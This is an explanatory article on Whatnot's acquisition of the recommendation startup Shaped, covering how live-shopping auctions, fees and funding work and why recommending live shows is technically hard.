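# Whatnot's acquisition of Shaped and the problem of discovery in live shopping

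## What are live shopping, Whatnot and a recommendation system?

Live shopping is selling through live video. It resembles a television shopping channel, except that viewers can ask the host questions, bid or buy without leaving the stream. Whatnot is an American company that runs a live-shopping marketplace. Independent sellers host the streams and ship the goods, and Whatnot supplies the app, the audience and the payment system. It is the largest live-shopping platform outside Asia, according to *How Whatnot's founders turned 100 investor rejections into an $20 billion live-shopping* (Glodek, 2026). In July 2026 Whatnot announced that it had bought Shaped, a startup. Shaped's software ranks products, sellers and other content for each user, according to Morton's *Whatnot Acquires Shaped As AI Push Expands Across Live Selling*.

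### A show from the buyer's side

The app opens to a feed, an ordered list of shows or products. According to Whatnot's help pages, the "For You" feed contains only shows that are live at that moment and mixes sellers the buyer follows with sellers new to them. Buyers can also browse more than 250 categories, from coins and trading cards to plants and electronics, according to *Whatnot Review* (2025) on the personal-finance blog Making Sense of Cents.

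Tapping on a show opens the seller's video. The seller holds up one item after another, talks about it and answers questions that viewers type into a chat beside the video. Through the chat, viewers can get much of the information that a written description gives in an ordinary online shop. For example, a viewer who wants to see the back of a card can ask the seller to turn it over.

Most items in a show sell by auction. The seller sets an opening price and a duration, then starts the auction. Many auctions last 30 seconds or less, according to Whatnot's bidding guide. A viewer can swipe a button to place the next valid bid, or enter a private maximum, called a Max Bid, and let the app raise the bid in steps up to that amount. If one viewer sets a Max Bid of $30 and the only rival stops at $18, the first viewer wins at one step above $18.

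Late bids normally extend the auction. Once fewer than ten seconds remain, each new bid resets the clock to a length the seller chose beforehand, according to Whatnot's *Start an auction during a show*. A seller can also choose "sudden death", in which late bids don't reset the clock and the highest bid when time runs out wins.

Buyers store a payment method and a delivery address before they bid in an auction. When the clock reaches zero, the app charges the winner for the item, shipping and tax, without a separate checkout. Bids are binding, but a winner has 24 hours to ask the seller to cancel, and the seller may refuse.

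Sellers can also use other formats, which Whatnot describes in its guide for buyers. They can offer items at a fixed price, cut a price for a few seconds in a flash sale, or give something away to attract a crowd. Trading card sellers run "breaks", in which several buyers each pay for a spot in an unopened box, and the seller opens it on camera and hands out the cards by a rule fixed in advance. The buyer of one spot might get every Grass-type Pokémon card in the box, or nothing of value. Buyers can also leave a bid before a show starts or buy from a seller's permanent shop, so they don't always need to be present. But the live auction is the core of the format, and an item can appear and be sold while an interested buyer is watching another seller's show.

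### How Whatnot earns money

Whatnot charges sellers only when an item sells. It takes two fees from each US sale. The first is a commission on the final price, excluding shipping and tax, of 8% in most categories and 4% for coins. The second is a payment processing fee of 2.9% of everything the buyer pays, including shipping and tax, plus $0.30. In Whatnot's example, a buyer pays $58.70 for a $50 item after shipping and tax. The commission is $4 and the processing fee is $2, so the seller keeps $44.

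The fixed 30 cents matter more on cheap goods. On a $10 item with $4.99 of shipping and $0.85 of tax, the commission is $0.80 and the processing fee is about $0.76. Together they take nearly 16% of the item's price, compared with 12% for the $50 item.

Since 21 September 2026, Whatnot has set each existing seller's commission by total sales over the previous four weeks, as Morton (2026) reports in *Whatnot Cuts Fees For High-Volume Sellers, Takes Aim At eBay Live*. Sellers below $15,000 still pay the standard rates given above. Those at $500,000 or more can pay 6.5% on sports items and trading card games, 5% on other collectibles, 4.5% on fashion and 4% on most other goods. The largest sellers negotiate rates as low as 3%. Morton interprets the change as a response to eBay, which in July published a 6% commission for most categories on its own live service. The gap between the two companies'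 commissions is smaller than it looks, because eBay also applies its percentage to shipping and tax.

Promotions change the rates further. *eBay, Whatnot Go Head-To-Head For Black Friday With 0% Seller Commissions* (Morton, 2026) reports that both companies offered sellers 0% commission around Black Friday. In mid-2026, Whatnot was also waiving commission on the part of a price above $1,500 in several collectible categories. That waiver may have ended, because an October example in *Whatnot fees for sellers* (Angle, 2026), a guide from the seller-software firm Nifty, applies the 8% commission to the full price of a $2,000 card.

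Advertising is a smaller source of income. Since May 2023, sellers have been able to buy the first position in their category's feed for 15 minutes, as Gagne and Maini (2024) describe in *Whatnot*, a profile for the research firm Contrary. A show's position in the feed can therefore depend on advertising as well as on a recommendation system.

The research firm Sacra estimates in *Whatnot* that the company's 2024 revenue was $359 million, about 12% of its $3 billion in sales. A share that large must include processing fees, out of which Whatnot pays its payment provider. Still, revenue rises and falls roughly in proportion to sales. If sales were $8 billion, a 1% increase would bring sellers another $80 million and, at Sacra's ratio, bring Whatnot a little under $10 million before costs. Even a small improvement in how buyers find shows could therefore pay for many engineers.

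### From Funko Pops to a $20 billion valuation

Grant LaFontaine and Logan Head founded Whatnot in Los Angeles in December 2019. Both had sold collectibles, and their first product was a resale site with ordinary listings. Glodek traces the live format to auctions on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Live shopping is a far larger business in China than in the United States. Head wrote the software in a few weeks, mostly shut away in the house the founders rented.

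They tried it out in July 2020 on their own stock of Funko Pops, vinyl figures of film characters and athletes. They listed half at fixed prices and offered the other half in a live show hosted by LaFontaine. The show took $5,000 in about two and a half hours. LaFontaine told Garfinkle (2026), in *Whatnot is worth $11.5 billion*, that this was more than he could have sold on eBay in a year. The result settled the company's direction, though a single show hosted by a founder was hardly a fair test of the two formats. The founders spoke to more than 100 investors before they raised their first $300,000.

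A marketplace's size is usually measured by gross merchandise value, the total value of the goods sold through it. Most of that money goes to the sellers. Whatnot's gross merchandise value passed $3 billion in 2024, more than double the year before. It had passed $6 billion for 2025 when CapitalG, one of the company's investors, wrote about that October's funding round, and it ended the year above $8 billion. Sellers sold more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the company release that PYMNTS summarised in *Live Commerce Platform Whatnot Raises $545 Million to Speed AI Expansion*. Whatnot is privately held, and these totals come from the company and its investors.

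In June 2026 Whatnot told Garfinkle that its sellers had passed one billion orders. LaFontaine added that the vast majority had come in the previous six months, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of "a couple million orders" on an average day. Two million a day for six months is about 365 million, or just over a third of the total. The sales figures also suggest that many of the orders came earlier, since buyers spent more than $11 billion in the two years before 2026. The one billion total is plausible, and growth was clearly fast, but not as sudden as LaFontaine implied.

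The price that investors put on the company rose along with sales, most steeply after the start of 2025:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| July 2022 | $260 million | $3.7 billion |
| January 2025 | $265 million | $4.97 billion |
| October 2025 | $225 million | $11.5 billion |
| August 2026 | $545 million | $20 billion |

The $20 billion in Fortune's August headline comes from the round in the last row, Whatnot's Series G, or seventh lettered round of investment. ICONIQ, Lightspeed and Avra co-led it, and Value Added Resource's *Whatnot Raises $545 Million At $20 Billion Valuation* lists Kleiner Perkins, Wellington Management and Standard Capital among the new investors. At that valuation, $545 million buys a little under 3% of the company. Whatnot had raised about $968 million by the previous October, according to Retail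 Technology Innovation Hub's *Whatnot bags Series F funding co-led by DST Global and CapitalG* (2025), so this round brought the total to roughly $1.5 billion.

Whatnot said it would spend the $545m from its Series G round on marketing to new buyers, trust and safety, new categories and countries, and seller tools, some with AI features (Vimal, 2026, *Whatnot raises $545m in Series G funding round, valuation hits $20bn*). The round came within a month of the Shaped announcement. More buyers, sellers and categories mean more shows on air at once, and no buyer can look through them all.

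### What a recommendation system does

A recommendation system is software that chooses which items to display to each user and in what order. Recommendation and search are both parts of discovery, which is how shoppers find shows, sellers and products they did not already know about. Most large recommendation systems work in a loop.

The loop starts when the app logs a viewer's actions, such as opening a show, leaving after four seconds, bookmarking another show or placing a bid. Software turns these logs into features, the individual pieces of input data for a model. Examples include a user's number of bids in the past hour and a seller's refund rate.

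Next, retrieval cuts all the available items to a shortlist, using quick and fairly crude tests. A viewer who follows the watch category gets watch shows on the shortlist, perhaps with some from sellers similar to those the viewer has bought from. For the "For You" feed, Whatnot first defines a set of eligible shows and uses past activity, such as bookmarked shows and followed categories, to find likely matches.

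Ranking then scores and orders the shortlist. Because the list is short, a ranking model can weigh many more features for each show, for instance to estimate how likely the viewer is to buy something there. Whatnot also considers the seller's conduct when it places shows, including how quickly the seller ships and how often orders end in a refund or cancellation.

These systems use two steps because the most accurate models are slow and users expect a feed at once. *Production Ranking Systems*, a review by Iqbal, Subedi and Aryafar, three engineers at the online retailer Overstock, traces the systems' layered design to this conflict. A fast test can first cut thousands of candidates to a few hundred, which the slower model then scores.

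Before the feed appears on screen, a final step may reorder it to suit the product's design. Shaped's *The Anatomy of Modern Ranking Architectures* places this step after scoring. A rule in this step might stop one seller from filling the whole screen.

The system then displays the feed and records the viewer's response. If the viewer skips the first show and bids in the third, engineers can use both actions to train the next version of the model. To find out whether a new version is better, they run an A/B test, an experiment that gives two random groups different versions and compares the results.

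This kind of learning is limited because the log records reactions only to what the system displayed. If a viewer would have loved a show that never appeared, the data contains no sign of it. Engineers therefore let the system display some choices it is uncertain about, to learn how good they are. This is called exploration.

Response time, which is how long the system takes to return a feed after a request, is easy to confuse with freshness, which is how recent the data behind the feed is. A system can respond quickly with a useless recommendation if its data is old. Suppose a sneaker collector opens the app at 8:00 in the evening and a feed appears in a fraction of a second. The stock data dates from 7:30, so the feed still puts at the top a show that sold its last pair in the collector's size at 7:40.

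Writers on the subject use "latency" for both response time and freshness. Chalk, which supplies Whatnot with software for handling features, gives the latency of its predictions as about 150 milliseconds, which is a response time. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* puts the latency of Whatnot's recommendations at "just minutes". That figure describes freshness, or how soon news such as a sold-out product can affect what the app recommends, since nobody would wait minutes for a feed to load. Because the two figures measure different things, both can be true of the same system.

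Cold start is the difficulty of making recommendations to a new user, or of recommending a new seller or show, with little or no history. On YouTube, for example, a user who has switched off watch history and has no significant earlier history sees a homepage with little more than a search bar and a menu. Whatnot asks new users to pick favourite categories when they sign up, according to Accio's *How does Whatnot work*, which gives the system some information about their interests before they start browsing. Chalk reports that its software cut Whatnot's cold-start delay from about 24 hours to less than one. An hour may be tolerable for a new user, but a seller's first show may end before the system has enough data to identify who would have wanted to watch it.

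## What did Whatnot acquire in July 2026?

On 15 July 2026, Whatnot announced that it had bought Shaped, a New York company that sold recommendation and search software to other businesses. Shaped's co-founder and chief executive, Tullie Murrell, joined Whatnot with nearly a dozen engineers and researchers. He leads Whatnot's new applied AI research group, which works on how buyers find live streams, sellers and products, according to GeekWire.

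Neither company disclosed the price, but it was probably small relative to Whatnot's valuation at the time, $11.5 billion. Shaped had raised about $10 million in its five years, and even ten times that would be less than 1% of Whatnot's valuation.

### Shaped before the sale

Murrell, Daniel Camilleri and Shai Bruhis founded Shaped in 2021. Murrell had worked on recommendation systems at Meta, and Camilleri had worked at Uber. They wanted to give ordinary companies the kind of ranking that otherwise took a large machine learning team. A customer connected its catalogue and records of what users did, and Shaped trained the models and returned the results.

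The startup database BounceWatch lists a $2 million seed round in April 2022. Shaped announced another $8 million in July 2024. The most prominent investor in that round was the Seattle venture firm Madrona, which also took a board seat. The two rounds add up to the $10 million total in AlleyWatch's *Whatnot Acquires Shaped to Bolster AI-Powered Discovery Across Its Live Commerce Platform* (2026). Madrona's partners had met Murrell more than a year before they invested, and Madrona's *Our Partnership with Shaped* gives his experience building these systems at Meta as a main reason for backing him. The sale to Whatnot came two days before the second anniversary of the 2024 round. Without a public sale price, outsiders can't tell whether Madrona made money on its investment.

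Shaped said it had hundreds of customers. They included Outdoorsy, a marketplace for outdoor travel, and Vox Media, which used the software to build a more personal news feed for New York Magazine, according to Modern Retail. Trela, a Brazilian grocery app, reported a 16% rise in average order value. Shaped published that figure without describing a comparison group, so other changes at Trela could explain some of the rise. The customer most similar to Whatnot was QVC, the television shopping company, which also sells through live video.

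In 2026 Shaped was still developing its product and looking for new uses for it. In January it launched ShapedQL, a query language for search, feeds and AI agents, according to Product Hunt's *Shaped*. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, and they often need to look things up to do so. By April, Shaped was advertising its software as a cheaper way to pick out the few documents an agent needs. In July, it became part of Whatnot to work on live shopping.

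### What the two companies want from the deal

Benzinga's *Whatnot Bets on AI Discovery With Acquisition of Shaped* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Fuentes, Whatnot's vice president of data and AI, expected Shaped's technology to further shorten the time needed to update recommendations, which his team had already cut from about a day to minutes. He also predicted "faster, more responsive and more personalized" recommendations in a remark to TechCrunch quoted in PYMNTS's *Watch. Comment. Buy. AI Powers Live Shopping’s Encore*.

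In the announcement on Shaped's website, Murrell wrote that live marketplaces require new ways to evaluate recommendations and explore uncertain choices. They also have to "balance a buyer's next purchase against the long-term health of the marketplace". For example, a feed full of established sellers might bring in the most money tonight, while new sellers find no audience and give up.

Fuentes's aim is easier to check than Murrell's because engineers can measure how old the data behind a feed is, while the health of a marketplace has no single measure and may take months to change. Neither man gave a target for sales, buyers or the number of sellers who find an audience, so outsiders have no agreed test of whether the purchase has worked.

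Whatnot's growth is part of the case for better recommendations. The company launched more than 45 new categories in the first half of 2026, after launching more than 35 in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS, Benzinga and Morton. AlleyWatch dates the 45 launches to the first half of 2025, but that must be wrong, because a company that had launched 45 categories by June 2025 would hardly report only "more than 35" for the full year. So in the months before it bought Shaped, Whatnot was adding categories at about two and a half times the previous year's pace.

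Whatnot also reported that cross-category buying had grown 170% in a year, which AlleyWatch interprets as buyers exploring well beyond what they came for. But Whatnot's total sales grew about as fast in 2025, so if the figure refers to the number or value of purchases, the typical buyer may have been no more likely to explore than before.

### Why Whatnot didn't just rent the software

Whatnot could have become a Shaped customer instead of buying the company. In June 2026 Shaped still offered subscriptions, with a free seven-day trial and separate plans for startups and larger product teams. Murrell described integrating Shaped's product into Whatnot as future work, which suggests that Whatnot wasn't already using it.

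Renting would also have suited Whatnot's habits. Nielsen (2023), in *Enabling a Self-Serve Data Culture at Whatnot with Data Observability*, quotes Fuentes: "We're mostly a buy versus build shop". Buying software in this sense usually means paying to use a supplier's product. Fuentes wanted the most value from the fewest people as quickly as possible, and he expected to bring some things in-house later. The interview comes from Monte Carlo, one of the suppliers Whatnot had chosen.

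Another supplier was Rockset, whose database could make new data searchable almost as soon as it arrived. Whatnot used the database to store and look up the events and features behind its home feed, according to Rockset's *Real-time AI* (2023). It replaced an older search system that needed slow updates whenever engineers added a new kind of data.

On 21 June 2024, OpenAI announced that it had bought Rockset to improve its own products. Rockset promised its customers "no immediate change" but said it would gradually move them off the service. Customers who paid by the month had 101 days, until 30 September, to leave, according to Rockset's *Announcement FAQs*. Those with contracts had to agree on separate plans. "Rockset customers are finished," one analyst said in TechTarget's *Rockset acquisition strengthens OpenAI's enterprise play*. If Whatnot was still using Rockset when OpenAI bought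 it, Whatnot had to replace a central part of its feed.

It is hard to tell how much this hurt Whatnot, because its suppliers' accounts are marketing material and seem to conflict. Rockset described a home feed that used real-time data in 2023. Chalk, which now supplies Whatnot's software for handling features, says the system it replaced computed billions of predictions overnight. Whatnot may have used Rockset for only part of the feed, or it may have gone back to overnight predictions after losing the service.

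The Rockset episode gave Whatnot a reason to own the software it depends on, but it can't fully explain why Whatnot bought Shaped. Whatnot went on to rent software from another supplier, Chalk, and by 2025 all of its core recommendation systems relied on it. Chalk's account of this is undated, but it gives $3 billion as Whatnot's sales for the previous year, which places it in 2025. If Whatnot had been worried mainly about losing a supplier, it would have had more reason to buy Chalk than Shaped, though Chalk may have been too expensive or not for sale.

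Whatnot seems to want to run more of this technology itself. In June 2026 it was advertising for engineers to take charge of the systems that collect and store features (*Feature Platform Engineer*). Those engineers could eventually replace Chalk, or they could run the systems around it.

A better explanation for the purchase is that Whatnot wanted control over the software. Shaped managed its service for customers, and in May 2026 it still listed a version for a customer's own cloud account as "coming soon". As a customer, Whatnot would have had to send Shaped a constant stream of data about its buyers unless it negotiated a special arrangement. It would also have had to ask Shaped for any deep change to the software.

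Customers could adapt Shaped's software to some extent without owning it. Outdoorsy's chief technology officer, Han Yuan, chose Shaped partly because his engineers could tailor its models to Outdoorsy's data. But Whatnot's needs are less common. Fuentes estimated in 2023 that 95% of businesses did not need real-time analytics or machine learning, while Whatnot, as a live platform, did. A supplier with hundreds of customers has limited reason to redesign its product around live auctions, which few of them run. As the owner, Whatnot can assign the whole team to that work and decide whether competitors may keep using the software.

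### Was it mainly a hire?

Whatnot's purchase of Shaped has several features of an acqui-hire, in which a company buys a startup chiefly to employ its staff. Shaped was small, its founder received a new group to lead, and the opening lines of its announcement are about engineers and researchers joining Whatnot. Murrell also argued that a company can't solve live recommendation by adjusting a standard system. If he is right, much of the software Whatnot needs doesn't exist yet, and Shaped's staff are worth more to Whatnot than the software they have already written.

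Whatnot also had a working recommendation system before the deal, and experienced people to run it. One of them, Casale (2024), had spent four years as technical lead of the teams that rank Instagram's feed and stories. Such a company has less use for a general-purpose product than a business with no machine learning team, the kind of customer Shaped originally had in mind.

However, both companies said they would use the technology. Fuentes spoke of plans to "incorporate their tech", and Murrell said he was thrilled to integrate Shaped's product into Whatnot. These statements are weak evidence, because executives have reason to praise a product they have just bought or sold. The product itself is somewhat better evidence. Paying customers relied on it, and Shaped's engineers had spent five years on it and released a major new part less than six months before the sale.

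Whatnot most likely wanted Shaped mainly for its team, and bought the company so that the team could bring its code. Whatnot had recruited Casale, a specialist, without buying his employer. But if it had hired Shaped's engineers one at a time, some might have gone elsewhere, and the rest would have had to leave their software behind. The engineers can now keep the useful parts and rewrite the others for live shows. How much they keep will depend on how well Shaped's methods fit Whatnot's existing system.

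A purchase of this kind loses much of its value if the staff leave. Buyers often hold back part of the payment for employees who stay, but neither company has disclosed such an arrangement. Reports of the deal give a role for only one of the three founders, Murrell. According to an undated entry in the startup directory Standout, Bruhis had moved on to another venture, so he may not have been part of the team that Whatnot hired.

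### What has happened since July

Shaped's other customers now faced the same question that Rockset's customers had faced two years earlier. "Nothing changes today," Murrell wrote. He promised Shaped would contact every customer about what came next and support them through "the transition", but he didn't say what they would be moving to. Shaped would have had little reason to mention a transition if it planned to keep its service running as before, so customers had good reason to start looking for a replacement.

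No shutdown date is public. The software directory Toolradar lists a free plan and a custom-priced plan for ShapedQL, citing Shaped's website on 13 October 2026. This is weak evidence that the service was still on sale, because a pricing page can stay online after a company stops taking customers. Even if it was on sale, a closure could still have been planned. If Shaped had given its customers 101 days, as Rockset did, they would have had until 24 October.

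The new research group's progress is harder to track from outside the company. Morton says its first task is to match buyers with relevant shows, sellers and products as stock and activity change. It isn't clear whether any of its work has reached the app. Whatnot had a team improving its recommendations before July, so a better feed this autumn wouldn't by itself show that the acquisition had helped.

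### How eBay and Coveo went about it

eBay has spread its money more widely. Morton compares the purchase of Shaped with three startups in which eBay's investment arm, eBay Ventures, holds stakes. Alitheon identifies individual objects from tiny surface details in ordinary photographs, which could help to expose fakes. Fleek helps wholesalers and resellers to grade and price secondhand clothes, and Whering lets people catalogue their own wardrobes. These stakes give eBay a view of several technologies at once, but an investor can't set a startup's engineers to work on its own feed. Whatnot can do that with Shaped's team, and it bears the whole cost if the work fails.

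Coveo, a Montreal company that sells search and recommendation software, made a purchase more like Whatnot's. On 29 October 2026 it announced it had bought Anglera, whose software extracts details such as dimensions, materials and compatibility from product information. Both Anglera and Shaped went through the startup programme Y Combinator. Nichols (2026) reports in *Coveo buys Y Combinator alum to bolster AI commerce search* that Coveo also kept the price private, but that its finance chief, Karine Hamel, called it a "modest upfront investment" and said another payment might follow in early 2028, depending on commercial performance.

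That second payment suggests that Coveo wanted a product it could sell. Coveo cites a 30-day A/B test at a clothing retailer, in which product pages with Anglera's data received 120% more visits from unpaid sources such as search results, and visits from AI assistants rose by 270%. These figures don't measure sales, but they could help Coveo win other retailers as customers. Fuentes and Murrell, by contrast, talked only about using Shaped's technology on Whatnot's own marketplace.

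## Why is a live show harder to recommend than a film or a catalogue product?

Tom Verrilli, Whatnot's chief product officer, explains the difficulty by comparing live shows with films. A film service can guess that someone who sits down at 7:30 on a Friday evening has about an hour free, and can suggest something that fits. The film is the same whenever the viewer watches it. In a live show, stock changes "second by second", Verrilli told Modern Retail, and Whatnot doesn't know beforehand what will happen or when the show will end.

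Products in an online catalogue are also fairly stable. A shop that recommends a kettle on Monday can usually still sell the same kettle on Thursday, and by then the shop has more sales data showing who buys it. *OneLive* (2026), a paper on recommending live streams, treats changing content as the most significant way live streams differ from short videos and products.

Content on Whatnot changes partly because sellers get through stock quickly. A seller who runs one auction a minute offers 180 items in three hours. The same seller may bring different goods the next day, so Verrilli wants recommendations to reflect what is in today's show rather than what the seller sold yesterday.

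### Shows that end without warning

How fast old data loses its value depends partly on how long shows last. Morton says some run for hours and others end within minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that shows last three hours on average and that a show's chance of ending in the next minute is the same however long it has been running. Of the shows on air when the system collects its data, the share still live L minutes later is then e^(-L/180), where e is about 2.718 and 180 is the average length in minutes.

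| Age of the data | Shows still live |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% |
| 5 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 1 day | 0.03% |

Whatnot includes only live shows in the "For You" feed, so day-old data wouldn't fill it with finished ones, but the system would have almost no data on the shows it could recommend. If the number of shows on air is steady, the same formula gives the share of current shows that had already started when the system collected its data. After a day that share is also 0.03%, so the system would have to assess nearly every show by the seller's past. Whatnot solved much of this problem by moving from overnight predictions to real-time ones.

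The turnover of live shows is large. Whatnot's systems process more than 500,000 hours of live video a week, according to Morton. If those hours are all broadcast shows, an average of about 3,000 shows are on air at any moment. If shows lasted three hours on average, about a thousand would end every hour and another thousand would start.

The constant rate is a simplification, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If every show lasted exactly three hours, 97% of those live at a given moment would still be live five minutes later, 67% an hour later and none a day later. Real lengths vary widely. *KuaiLive-M3* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) found that 80.6% of broadcasts on Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video and live-streaming platform, lasted no more than eight hours. A constant rate with a three-hour average would put that share at 93%. Kuaishou's longest broadcasts include news channels that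 are always on, so Whatnot's shows may be closer to the constant-rate model.

By this measure, most of the benefit comes from cutting the delay from a day to minutes. Going from five minutes to one adds only about two percentage points. Delay matters much more for a single item, because even with a one-minute delay, a 30-second auction can start and finish before data about it reaches the feed.

### One auction in a three-hour show

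Suppose a buyer would love a particular jacket, and the seller will auction it for 30 seconds at some unannounced point in a three-hour show. The app recommends the right show, and the buyer opens it at a random moment and stays for ten minutes. To see any of the auction, the buyer has to arrive while it is running or in the ten minutes before it starts. That window is 10.5 minutes out of 180, so the chance is about 6%. The other 94% of the time, the buyer leaves without seeing the jacket and may conclude that the recommendation was bad.

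A buyer is more likely to see something they like when a show has plenty of suitable stock. If the seller has 12 jackets the buyer would like, spread at random through the three hours, the chance of seeing at least one is about 51%. A show with many fairly good matches can therefore be a better recommendation than a show with one perfect item.

Engineers at Kuaishou have tried to predict what a seller will offer next. Their paper, *LiveForesighter* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2025), reports that valuable actions such as purchases usually require more than ten minutes of viewing. Whether a viewer who clicks on what is on screen now goes on to buy therefore depends on what the seller does later.

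Their system makes two forecasts. For the first, it counts actions such as clicks, comments and orders in each show every 30 seconds and predicts the next five counts, covering two and a half minutes. This helps it detect when a show is getting busy. On Kuaishou, sellers often talk about a product at length before putting it on sale, and the number of people entering the show jumps when they do.

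For the second forecast, the system uses the products a seller has already sold to predict the category of the next one. This is possible because sellers tend to group related goods, such as coats with jackets and sweaters, or concealer with foundation. The engineers settled for predicting one of about 5,000 narrow categories because predicting the exact product would have taken too much time and storage. Whatnot could learn from such a forecast that more jackets are likely, but not that the jacket a buyer wants will come up in the next ten minutes.

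### Items and sellers with no history

Many recommendations depend on many people choosing the same item. If thousands of people who liked one film also liked another, a service can suggest the second film to the next person who likes the first. But a secondhand jacket sells only once, so by the time the service has the best evidence of who wanted it, nobody else can buy it. Such items matter a great deal to Whatnot. Verrilli told Retail Brew (2025) that the company's fashion business began largely as an online version of thrift shopping.

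Some of Whatnot's stock, such as sealed boxes of trading cards, repeats. For one-off goods, a system can compare details such as brand, size and condition with what a buyer has liked before. Without those details, it has to rely mostly on the seller's record.

New sellers are hard to recommend because they have no record. Whatnot says the most important signals for its "For You" feed include a seller's average order value and how often people have interacted with the seller in the past few weeks. It orders channels in the category feeds by how much activity each has recently generated. A newcomer therefore starts near the bottom and attracts few viewers, which leaves the system little data to learn from. One way to address this is to deliberately show newcomers to some buyers, a form of exploration.

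Data from Kuaishou suggests that a recommender can have very little evidence about each live broadcast. Guo and colleagues followed about 22,000 users for four weeks in March 2026. Just one user in the sample watched 60.4% of the broadcasts in the data, and only 0.1% of broadcasts had more than 100 viewers from the sample. The broadcasts may have had more viewers overall, because Kuaishou has about 400 million daily users and the sample included only a tiny fraction of them. Still, a model trained on this sample would have only one person's behaviour to learn from for most broadcasts.

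A new seller also has little time. On average, the Kuaishou broadcasts had their largest audiences early and then steadily lost viewers. Guo and colleagues conclude that a system that is slow to show a broadcast may miss the best chance to build its audience. The early peak may be partly due to Kuaishou's promotion of new broadcasts or to loyal followers who arrive at the start, so Whatnot's shows may not follow the same curve. If they do follow it, a seller whose show becomes easier to recommend after an hour has missed the peak.

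### Interests that change during a show

A buyer's interests can change within minutes. Suppose a collector bids $140 for a pair of sneakers at 8:10 and loses. For the next few minutes, any show about to sell the same sneakers is an excellent recommendation. At 8:20 the collector wins a pair elsewhere, and the recommendation becomes nearly worthless. Murrell wrote in his announcement for Shaped that every interaction on a live marketplace "shifts what should be ranked next".

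Most of those interactions reveal little. The median user in the Kuaishou sample watched 415 different broadcasts in four weeks, or about 15 a day, and many of those visits were probably casual. Stronger evidence, such as a follow or a payment, is scarce. Gu, Tavares and colleagues report in *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* that viewers on Twitch, an entertainment live-streaming service, follow a channel nearly 90 times less often than they click on one, and spend money even less often.

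Some of the strongest evidence of a viewer's interest also arrives late. A Twitch viewer may watch a channel several times over several weeks before following it. If engineers label that viewer uninterested after an hour, they train the model on a false label, but if they wait two weeks to find out, they train it on two-week-old data. Twitch trains one model on immediate viewing and others on chats, follows and spending over 14 days.

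Whatnot has an advantage in recommending live shows, because a bid is a strong sign of interest and can come within seconds of a viewer's arrival. But it can take days or weeks to find out whether that viewer asks for a refund or buys from the seller again. A system that learns only from quick actions could favour shows that attract excited buyers who are later disappointed.

### Listings that don't describe the item

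Faster software can't make up for information that nobody recorded. About 90% of the products sold on Whatnot have generic listings, which don't say what the item is, according to *Fashion is now the largest category on Whatnot* (Parisi, 2026). Morton gives "item as shown", "random pull" and "listen for size" as typical examples.

Sellers have a good reason to leave details out of their listings, since they will describe each item on camera anyway. Whatnot estimates that generic listings saved sellers eight million hours in 2025. For a seller with 180 items, typing for one minute per item would add three hours of work to a three-hour show.

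The viewer hears the size and brand, but the recommendation system doesn't receive them as data. A search for a medium denim jacket can't match a listing called "item as shown". Forecasting like Kuaishou's would also be difficult, because a list of past sales that reads "item as shown" 50 times doesn't help predict the next item.

Sellers on Whatnot can choose between two kinds of listing for a show. A temporary listing has fewer required fields and expires when the show ends, though a seller can still give it a precise name. A "Quality Listing" has photos and full details, and Whatnot tells sellers that it makes an item easier to discover. Once a seller publishes a listing, buyers can view it, save it or place a pre-bid, which is a bid left before the auction starts.

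Pre-bids offer a way around the ten-minute problem, because a buyer who finds the jacket beforehand and leaves a bid doesn't have to be watching during the 30 seconds when it is up for auction. But the buyer can find it only if the seller has described it in advance.

Another approach is to extract the information from the video. *Foresight Prediction Enhanced Live-Streaming Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that converts segments of a stream into codes for their content, then uses past codes to predict future ones. On Whatnot, similar software might recognise a denim jacket from the picture or the seller's words, without a typed description. But it couldn't do this until the seller held the jacket up, so it wouldn't help a buyer searching the day before.

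### Do better listings cause sales?

Whatnot has published three figures in support of better listings. The first is that 91% of new buyers made their first purchase through a non-generic listing. At its April summit, Whatnot told sellers this was because new buyers "don't trust 'random pulls'".

If Parisi is right that about 10% of all sales come from detailed listings, those listings are about nine times as common among first purchases (91%) as among sales in general. Both figures can be right only if first purchases make up no more than about 11% of all sales, which is plausible for a marketplace with many regular customers. If first purchases are 5% of sales, for example, only about 6% of regular customers' purchases come from detailed listings.

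Trust alone probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. New buyers may also arrive more often through a search or an advertisement for a particular product, and those routes tend to lead to items with a description. In that case, detailed listings do help newcomers find things, but adding details to every $3 item in a fast auction might bring in few extra buyers. Some newcomers would also have bought something else if the detailed listing hadn't been there.

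The second figure is that orders with a pre-bid are worth about 45% more on average. This could easily happen without pre-bids raising prices. Suppose a seller describes the $58 items in advance, because they are worth the effort, and sells the $40 items as "item as shown". Only the $58 items can attract pre-bids, so orders with a pre-bid are worth 45% more.

Pre-bids could still raise some prices by adding a competitor. If an item would otherwise go for a little over $18 to a viewer willing to pay $30, an absent buyer's pre-bid of $25 would push the price above $25. But a pre-bid of $15 would not affect the price, and nobody can tell from the 45% average how often each case occurs.

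The third figure is the weakest evidence. Fashion is Whatnot's largest category by number of orders, but it converts interest into purchases at about a third of the rate of sports cards and memorabilia. Poor listings may contribute, but so may sizing, because clothes have to fit. If only a third of the viewers in a clothing show wear the size on offer, conversion could be a third as high even with perfect descriptions. Better data could help by sending people to shows that sell their size, but comparing categories doesn't measure that benefit.

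Detailed listings are associated with first purchases and larger orders, but the figures don't measure how many sales better listings would add. Whatnot could measure that with an A/B test of a new listing tool among sellers, but buyers might move from sellers without the tool to sellers with it, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit. Introducing the tool to whole categories or countries at different times would reduce that problem, provided Whatnot also counted sales from generic listings.

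### Templates and the Shopify link

Whatnot is trying to collect more product data without slowing sellers down. Its listing templates let a seller prepare a reusable group, such as jackets, then press buttons for brand, size, condition and colour while each item is on screen. These details appear during the auction and on the receipt and packing slip.

Templates will probably improve future recommendations more than they help buyers find the item on sale. If the seller picks "medium" for a jacket during a 30-second auction, buyers who weren't already watching have almost no time to find the jacket, and no one can pre-bid anymore. But after a few shows, Whatnot would know which sellers regularly offer medium jackets and which buyers bid against each other for them.

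Whatnot is testing a tool called Snap Listing for items that sellers list in advance. The seller takes one to eight photos and picks a category, and the software suggests a title, description, shipping profile and other details for the seller to check. Sellers can also put several sizes or colours of one product in a single listing, although Whatnot's *Variants for Sellers* describes this only for fixed-price items.

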